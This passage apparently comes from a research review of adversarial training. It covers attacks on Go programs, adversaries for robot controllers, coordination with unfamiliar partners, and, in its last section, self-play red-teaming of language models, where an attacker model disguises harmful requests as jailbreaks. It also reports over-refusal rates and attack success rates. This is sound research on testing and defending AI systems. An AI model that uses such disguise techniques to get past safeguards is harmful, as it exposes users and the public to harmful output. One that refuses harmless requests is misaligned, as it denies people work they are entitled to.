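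However, an experiment with networks trained on human games suggests that self-play is not the only cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a purely convolutional network with ResTNet, a network of the same depth that they built by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. To save computing time, they trained both on a million games between strong human players rather than by self-play. Each network then played 720 games against Wang and colleagues' adversary, starting from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, so a network can have this weakness without training by self-play. This is probably because rings are rare in human games too, though Ju and colleagues did not test this explanation.

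ResTNet lost only 24%, which suggests that the network's design does matter. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet, which weakens the result as evidence of robustness. KataGo had also done well against the original adversary after its first repair, until Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary. The two transformer results are compatible, since a design can reduce mistakes in known positions and still leave many for an adaptive attacker to find.

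The nine-round experiment gives another reason to doubt that too little exploration is the whole problem. KataGo learned to handle the ring variants it saw but still failed on others. If it had failed only because self-play never produced rings, showing it many of them should have fixed the weakness, so poor generalisation was also at fault. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the weakness comes from deep learning more generally.

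A more direct test would be to train a strong Go program with a population method or DeepNash's method, and then train adversaries against it. Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest such methods as possible remedies, but neither team tried them. The exploiters in league training might find attacks like the ring automatically, but they would still have to find enough variants of them.

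### How much harder did the attacks become?

The defences had some effect. The table shows how often adversaries beat the vision transformer and the different versions of KataGo. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train its target. These figures come from Tseng and colleagues, who estimate that KataGo's original training took more computation than Wang and colleagues did.

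| Defence | Attack | Target's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's computation relative to target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022) | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
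| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because its training was short and the adversary's total includes the original attack on KataGo. The adversary's extra training against the transformer took less computation than training the transformer did.

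When KataGo searched a lot, the defended versions lost less often than the undefended one. The separately trained attack on the nine-round version stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A second new attack won 5% at that level. With less search, the defence made little difference to the compute an attack needed. At 256 visits, the first of these attacks was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, which was less compute than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

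It is hard to predict how much a failing attack would gain from further training. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high levels of search. The last adversary in the nine-round series also found weaknesses in the final KataGo at high visit counts that both separately trained attacks missed. A developer who had tried only those two attacks could have concluded that the program was safe with enough search.

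Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and that faster ways of finding varied attacks would help most. Their results do not show how large the collection would have to be. In Go, at least, the developer can judge every attack by who won the game, and attackers are limited to legal moves.

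All these tests used networks from May 2024 or earlier. That month, KataGo's developers began to release a larger type of network, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed changes. No attacks on KataGo's newer networks appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the win rate of more than 97% that Wang and colleagues measured against a network from 2022. It is unknown whether a newly trained adversary would beat the current KataGo.

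## Does an adversary in training make controllers and robots more robust?

A robot that learned to walk in a simulator may face a more slippery floor, a heavier load or an inaccurate sensor in the real world. These differences need not be deliberate, but researchers can treat them as an opponent's moves because many of them act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to train simulated robots against an adversary that learns when and how to push.

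### A disturbance that learns

The method trains two policies, a protagonist μ that controls the robot and an adversary ν that disturbs it. If R(μ, ν) is the protagonist's expected total reward, the goal is to find

max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν).

The protagonist and the adversary play a zero-sum game. They take turns learning, starting with the protagonist, and each is held fixed while the other learns. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same alternation for small aircraft.

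The designer decides where the adversary can push the robot and how hard. If the adversary can apply no force, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it can apply too much, it can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

In one task, the protagonist had to balance a pole on a cart. When the cart was still, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction it was already leaning. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

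Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary and 50 without for each of five tasks, then varied mass and friction for two of the robots. The adversarially trained policies earned more reward at most combinations of mass and friction. They also did better when the researchers froze the policies and trained a new adversary against them, though the new adversary could push only in the ways the old one could. With no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 8% higher on a walking task and 7% higher on a running task, but about 1% lower on hopping and swimming.

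### Instability in a simple system

The alternating updates can fail even when a single number x describes the whole system. In an example from Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the controller learns a number K and the adversary a number L, and at each step

new x = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) x.

The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, since x then shrinks towards zero. The controller tries to minimise the sum over time of

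x² + (Kx)² − 2.07(Lx)²,

and the adversary tries to maximise it. The controller therefore pays for error and effort, while the adversary pays for the disturbances it causes.

When K is −4.6 and L is 0, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. If the adversary then trains while K stays fixed, it raises L. When L reaches about 2.5, the factor is 1 and x stops shrinking, but the adversary still gains about 9.5x² per step after subtracting the penalty for its disturbances. Its total score therefore has no upper limit, and training pushes the system into instability.

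Training can still fail from a better starting point. If K is −6.6, the adversary has a finite best response, L = −2.56, and the system remains stable. But if the controller then trains for long enough against that fixed adversary, it makes the system unstable. The adversary incurs a penalty of 13.6x² per step for its disturbances, which counts as the controller's gain. By weakening its control, the controller can reduce its own penalty below that amount, so it gains from letting x grow.

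Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a more careful procedure converges to the equilibrium for linear systems with costs of this kind. It starts with a controller that keeps the adversary's best score finite, then trains the adversary to its best response before each small update of the controller. They also describe how to find such a controller by reducing how much it can amplify a disturbance. The proof does not cover neural-network controllers. The failures occurred with exact gradients, so noisy data and neural networks did not cause them.

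### Several adversaries instead of one

A robot trained against a single adversary may also learn behavior that fails when the adversary changes. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. If the direction changes randomly at every step, the gusts roughly cancel out. Neither kind of training prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

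Their remedy is to train several adversaries from different random weights and pick one at random for each episode. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes, while the robot learns from all of them. The table shows average rewards in eight tests with unfamiliar combinations of friction. The last column is for domain randomisation, in which the designer randomly varies physical properties, here mass and friction, during training.

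| Simulated robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one helped the hopper a lot but the ant hardly at all. In a longer series of tests on the hopper, performance tended to decline as the number of adversaries rose above three. Total training was the same in every case, so each adversary in a larger population was trained less.

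Domain randomisation did best on two robots but did worse than no protection on the half-cheetah, where the policy had specialised in low friction and did poorly in other conditions. With a better range of friction values, domain randomisation became the most robust method there too. Using adversaries spares the designer from having to find a good range, although someone still has to decide what the adversaries can do.

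Vinitsky and colleagues also tested each robot against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but much worse against the unfamiliar ones, while robots trained with three generally coped with both their own adversaries and unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar adversaries had not trained against the robots they faced, so an adaptive adversary might have done more damage.

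### Why the adversary needs a reason to hold back

Some adversaries design the training environment rather than push the robot. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), an adversary places the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point in a maze. An adversary trained only to minimise the agent's score can wall off the goal. The agent then scores nothing whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

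Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner, the antagonist, which attempts the same course. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This difference estimates regret, the gap between the protagonist's score and the best possible score on that course. The invented scores below show how the rule works.

| Course | Protagonist | Antagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
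| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to go round | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the protagonist's score chooses the walled-off goal, while one that maximises regret chooses the single wall. Faster solutions earn more, so the antagonist scores higher on the single wall than in the long maze. Maximising regret therefore steers the adversary towards the easiest course that the protagonist can't yet handle. Once the protagonist matches the antagonist's score of 0.8 on the single wall, the regret there falls to zero and the long maze becomes the better choice.

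Regret also changes which policy counts as best. Suppose a timid policy scores 0 on each of two courses, while a capable one scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. The timid policy has the better worst score, 0 against −1, but its greatest regret is 100, compared with 1 for the capable policy. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the scores for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising the greatest regret produces such a policy.

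In tests on mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents trained against a score-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. In a separate test, when a score-minimising adversary could push the hopper at full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable.

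PAIRED still failed in most trials on the hardest mazes, and its estimate of regret makes a solvable course look worthless if neither the agent nor the antagonist can solve it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that learned course designers also tend to produce too little variety, and usually do worse than generating random courses and replaying those with high estimated regret. Random generation becomes less useful in large environments, where few random courses require the hardest skills, such as finding a key to unlock a door. Their designer builds each course while the agent explores it, so it gets quicker feedback on which parts caused trouble. It outperformed the earlier methods, especially in larger mazes.

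PAIRED's guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that provably converges in the zero-sum case and beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

Another way to restrain an adversary is to penalise it when the robot is already close to failure, for example because its torso is too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. After training, they froze each robot and trained a new adversary to attack it. On a running task, their robots averaged 300 points under attack, compared with 258 for the method of Pinto and colleagues. The standard deviation was about 50 for both methods over only five training runs, so the evidence for an improvement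 is weak.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, train a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, against an adversary that they penalize for every attack. The adversary therefore attacks the robot's sensors and movements only when the robot is vulnerable. They argue that constant attacks make a robot overcautious instead of fixing its weaknesses, and report that their training improved the real robot's movement over difficult terrain.

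### Regret and the wrong goal

An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

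Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the average score by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce a mouse that heads for the corner wherever the cheese is. An adversary that maximises regret would present the 1% of mazes where this mouse fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent sees the whole maze and training brings its greatest regret within 0.01 of the minimum, its average score will be at most 0.01 below the best possible under any later mix of the same mazes.

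The proof requires that the adversary can produce mazes that reveal when an agent has learned the wrong goal, and that the reward is correct in those mazes. In experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods learned the wrong goal less often than agents trained on random mazes, but they sometimes still did.

### Three ways to train a wind-farm controller

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared three training schemes on a simulation of two turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine slows the air that reaches the back one, but a controller can increase total power by turning the turbines slightly to steer this wake aside.

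The adversary falsified the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. It received the true values, while the controller received only the false ones. Each error had a limit, such as 10 degrees for wind direction, and could change by at most a tenth of that limit every ten seconds. The controller's reward was the farm's power relative to that of the same farm without wake steering, and the adversary's reward was the reverse.

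- In the arms race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against that controller.
- In "synthetic self-play", each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random sensor noise, chosen with equal probability.
- In simultaneous self-play, one controller and one adversary learned at the same time.

The researchers chose the strongest controller and adversary from each scheme and tested them against each other, along with a controller trained only on random noise. The arms-race controller had the best worst-case result, 7.9% more power than the farm produced without steering. The noise-trained controller's worst case was a loss of 39%. In one attack, the adversary made the back turbine's power appear to be zero, and the noise-trained controller commanded turns so extreme that they would probably have broken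 a real turbine.

In nearly every round, training against all earlier adversaries gave the best results both with accurate sensors and with ordinary noise, although the controller forgot how to handle accurate sensors after the eighth round. Arms-race controllers also forgot such conditions at times and later relearned them. Simultaneous self-play ended with the adversary dominating the controller, but simultaneous learning may not be the only cause, because this training setup also ran one simulation at a time instead of six in parallel.

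The arms race's win is less certain than the figures suggest. Most of its controllers did badly against a broad range of adversaries, and the researchers picked the winning one after testing them all. They did not train new adversaries against the chosen controllers for the final comparison, which used only five sets of wind conditions. Quick and colleagues warn that repeating the training with different random seeds would almost certainly change the results.

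They also tested a controller that uses a model of the wind farm to calculate how to turn the turbines. Several adversaries eliminated nearly all of its power gain, but its design prevented them from pushing power below what the farm would produce without steering. This protection relied on the true wind direction as a reference, which the learned controllers did not have.

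## Does self-play prepare an agent for partners it has not met?

Many agents will have to work with people, or with agents from another developer. An agent and such a partner can fail together if they expect different things of each other, even though the partner isn't trying to make the agent fail. For example, two drivers who meet on a road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. An agent that has only met copies of itself will have settled on one side, and its training will not have prepared it for a partner who chooses the other.

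### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. The levers have no labels, so the players cannot tell the nine 1-point levers apart.

| What the agent learns to pull | Score with a copy of itself | Average score with an agent from a separate run of the same training |
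|---|---|---|
| One of the nine 1-point levers | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| The 0.9-point lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-play optimizes only the values in the middle column. It settles on one of the nine levers at random, and a second run will probably settle on a different one. The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can both single out, but self-play never chooses it because an agent and its copy score higher on any of the others.

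Write J(π₁, π₂) for the team's expected score. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a shuffle of the nine equal levers. A habit of pulling the third lever is useless if the partner's third lever is a different one, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

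Other-Play works only if the partner was trained in a similar way. An Other-Play agent scores 0 when paired with an agent from ordinary self-play, which always pulls a 1-point lever.

### Private codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. Hu and colleagues started from SAD, a leading self-play method. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then tested them in cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs. The extra task in the table was to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard.

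| Training method | Score with itself | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column do not show the problem. One SAD agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colours so that agents cannot attach a private meaning to any single colour. But one Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

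Twenty members of a board game club played with two bots. With the best Other-Play bot, they averaged 15.75 points and lost 45% of games by making three mistakes. With a self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost 85% of games that way. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 points with bots that differed from it only in their random seed. Good scores with similarly trained agents are therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

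### Cooking with strangers

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen, fill pots with onions and earn points together for each soup they serve. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a network that had learned to imitate recorded games between people.

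Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second human model that the researchers had reserved for testing. They were also inflexible with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with anyone going the other way until the person gave in. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

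In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about the same in the other two. Carroll and colleagues left out games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the human-model agent's overall advantage over ordinary self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

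Training in a population did not help here, but this method tunes agents by copying the best one, and the population of only three agents had little variety.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a more varied population. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each separately and from a different random start. Save a copy of each before training, about halfway to its final score, and at the end.
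2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to work with all of them.

The separate runs produce different conventions, and the early copies stand in for less skilled partners. Because these partners are fixed, the new agent has to adapt to them.

With a model of human play as its partner, the new agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. The average was 4.7 when the agent's training included no untrained or half-trained partners. It was 8.4 when the agent trained with only four original agents instead of 32, along with their early copies. Practice with less skilled partners therefore mattered more than the number of separate training runs.

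Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with the different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, ahead of teams with an agent trained with a model of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the others, but only narrowly to the one trained with the human model. That model had learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen, so a better model might have reversed the result.

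A population of 32 agents that trained with each other also did worse than Fictitious Co-Play. Partners who share a score gain by becoming alike, whereas competitors have a reason to find strategies that their rivals can't handle. The 32 agents in Fictitious Co-Play stayed different because they never trained with each other.

This kind of diversity would not solve the lever game. Fully trained self-play agents all pull 1-point levers, so a newcomer that trains with them learns to do the same. Hu and colleagues trained a population in Hanabi and got poor cross-play. Overcooked may be easier because an agent can watch its partner for hundreds of moves and adjust.

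Self-play partners also do not reproduce what people do for reasons other than the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Self-play partners all learn to make onion soup, so an agent trained with them spoils the plans of a person who dislikes onions and has started on tomatoes. The paper proposes adding partners with such preferences to the agent's training.

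In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also find that a variety of partners often isn't enough. They create altered versions of the game by blocking some of its states, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens, and reports better results with unfamiliar agents and models of human players than earlier methods achieved. Carroll and colleagues had suggested varying the kitchens in 2019, because an agent might then have to learn more general ways to cooperate.

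### Diplomacy and human conventions

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their moves at the same time. Players can support each other's attacks, but a supporting order has to match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so allies have to guess each other's plans.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. It was still easy to exploit in this version, since an opponent trained specifically against it won about 90% of games.

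DORA had a different weakness in the seven-player game. It was strong among its own copies but slightly below average among players with a more human style. Seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or about 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA also did poorly among copies from a separate training run, where a single copy scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run it came from. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that each run had probably reached a different equilibrium, and that none of these was the one people play.

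Starting self-play from a policy that imitates people helps, but the agent can still drift away from human play as it trains. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised drift throughout training. In their method each player maximises

expected score − λ × distance from human play,

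where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to

(probability that a person would choose it) × exp(expected score / λ).

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move is worth 0.1 more. The policy chooses the rarer move 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01.

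The choice of equilibrium matters in Diplomacy, so the reference policy here is human play and stays fixed, whereas DeepNash kept updating its reference policy. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, predicts the other players' moves by assuming that many of them stay close to human play. It uses a small λ for its own moves, so it can depart from human play when doing so improves its expected result.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program.

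| Program | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus (two versions) | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% and 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to a model that imitates people | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% |

DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, while the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot. But in games among programs, Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot 18%. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also used a fixed model of human play, this time in Hanabi, to keep the agent from drifting away from human play.

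The full game of Diplomacy includes private conversations between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combined human-regularised self-play with a language model trained on players' messages. Cicero planned moves for itself and its allies, then wrote messages to match. In 40 games in an online league, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

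Cicero's results show that an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar people in a difficult game, but they don't separate the effect of human-regularised training from the effect of the language model. The no-press tournament is better evidence of the training's effect. The league was also a weak test of whether Cicero could be exploited, because its opponents didn't know they were playing a program and had no reason to look for its weaknesses.

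### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on a lot of text about human conventions, so they might cooperate more easily. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which uses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for 1 point or less.

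If Alice and Bob have agreed on a code, signalling with the light earns 10 points every time. Without a code, Bob is as likely to guess wrong as right, so using the light earns 0 on average. Removing the wall always earns 5, so strangers should do that.

Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each treated its own interpretation as the usual one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. Without being told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

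Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, normally made the safe choice. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same written principles for coordination, they consistently chose the safe 5 points. This remedy works when developers can agree on the principles in advance.

*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) found a similar gap when separate instances of language models had to communicate through a signalling game. Across seven models, pairs of different models consistently did worse than pairs of the same model. The models did not learn the game by self-play, so self-play is not the only source of mismatched conventions.

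In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had agents write policies as computer code and improve them using only the results of self-play. The agents achieved the best results so far on Overcooked V2 and Yokai, two tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Self-play therefore does not always produce private conventions, at least when it starts from a capable language model. These results may differ from those in the cat-and-dog game because Hayler and colleagues' agents had to act without practice.

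### Why the zero-sum guarantee does not carry over

At an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake cannot hurt the agent. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses a branch that earns it 3 points if the opponent replies well and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses a branch that earns both players 8 points if its partner replies well, but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

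Zero-sum players also don't need to agree on an equilibrium. Suppose two training runs reach different equilibria of a game with value v, and the first player from one run meets the second player from the other. The first player's policy guarantees a score of at least v, and the second player's policy limits that score to v, so the score is exactly v. In the lever game, both players pulling the same lever is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, but players from different equilibria pull different levers and score 0.

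An agent could still prepare for the worst possible partner. If it pulls each 1-point lever with probability 9/91 and the 0.9 lever with probability 10/91, it averages 9/91 of a point, or about 0.1, whatever its partner does. No policy can guarantee a higher average, but two players who both pull the 0.9 lever score about nine times as much.

Diplomacy is zero-sum among all seven players, but two of them can both gain at the others' expense by cooperating, which requires compatible expectations. Cicero's developers point out that self-play without human data may not produce such expectations, even with unlimited computing power. Self-play did produce superhuman programs for six-player poker, and the developers suggest this may be because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

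## How do language models train against each other for safety?

Unlike Go, a contest between a model that writes hostile requests and a model that should withstand them has no built-in rules for deciding who has won. Researchers must choose those rules, and a bad choice can reward the wrong behaviour in either model.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to Perez and colleagues (2022), who trained one language model to attack another, fixed model, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. MART (2023) updated attacker and target in alternating rounds, and Ma and colleagues (2023) described the contest as a game between separate agents. More recent methods use reinforcement learning to train both sides on attacks and responses that the current models have just produced.

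### One round of the game

Most of these methods repeat the same loop:

1. A dataset supplies a seed, which is a plainly worded request. Some seeds are harmful, and others are harmless but resemble harmful ones.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed. It tries to disguise a harmful request and to make a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and responds to it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, scores the exchange.
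5. Training makes the attacks and responses that scored well more likely.

The table shows this scoring for Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method, if avoiding harm and refusing correctly are each worth one point. The game is zero-sum apart from some smaller terms.

| Rewritten request | Defender's response | For avoiding harm | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
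| Harmful | Safe answer that isn't a refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, a defender that refused everything would always score the maximum of 2. If half are harmless, that defender averages only 1, while one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones still averages 2. The harmless seeds also give the attacker an incentive to find over-refusal (refusals of harmless requests).

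*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on 5,000 harmful goals, with the highest defence reward for a refusal. A model could have earned that reward every time by refusing everything. The trained models didn't do this, but they refused about 25% of the safe requests in a test of over-refusal, compared with 28% to 36% for the other defences. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much of the over-refusal came from training.

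The attacker must also preserve the seed's intent. If it could turn harmless seeds into harmful ones, the defender would again receive no requests it should answer. Self-RedTeam therefore gives the attacker a bonus when the judge puts the rewritten request in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless, and a penalty otherwise. Even so, when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%.

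The attacker has more incentive to change a request's intent if the judge scores refusals by the seed instead of the rewritten request, as in *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026). The attacker could then remove the harmful part of a request, and the defender would lose points for answering the harmless remainder. MAGIC's reward formula has no term to discourage this.

### One model in both roles

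Self-RedTeam assigns the shared model its role through an instruction. Liu and colleagues used one model partly because a second would roughly double the memory needed. They also wanted the model to find its own blind spots rather than adapt to the habits of an outside attacker.

In both roles the model reasons before it writes, and its opponent never sees the reasoning. The model gets a small reward for putting its reasoning and answer in separate, marked parts. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model called WildGuard, labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

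The 26,000 seed requests come from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of harmful and harmless requests, with equal numbers of each. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged so that it also practises on plain requests.

The same weights play both attacker and defender, and the two roles receive opposite rewards, so the training algorithm compares each score with the average for its own role. Suppose the defender averages 1.5 and the attacker −1.5. An attack that scores 0 is much better than usual for an attacker, but it would look average if the algorithm pooled the two roles. Liu and colleagues found that keeping the averages separate was critical.

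They also optionally mix in 30,000 supervised examples to preserve the model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation. The original model wrote the answers, so training on them mostly reinforces how it used to respond.

Liu and colleagues trained five models this way, all with the supervised examples. In the table, "disguised harmful requests" are the adversarial harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and the attack success rate is the share of them that got a harmful response. "Harmless look-alikes" are safe requests worded like jailbreaks. All figures are percentages.

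| Model | Attack success before | After | Look-alikes answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.6 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2 | 37.2 | 99.2 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5 | 21.4 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed | 99.1 | 24.0 | 99.2 | 80.6 |

The last row suggests that self-play can build refusal behaviour almost from nothing, though that model also began to refuse about a fifth of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. All five models still gave harmful responses to more than 20% of the disguised requests.

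### What the learning opponent added

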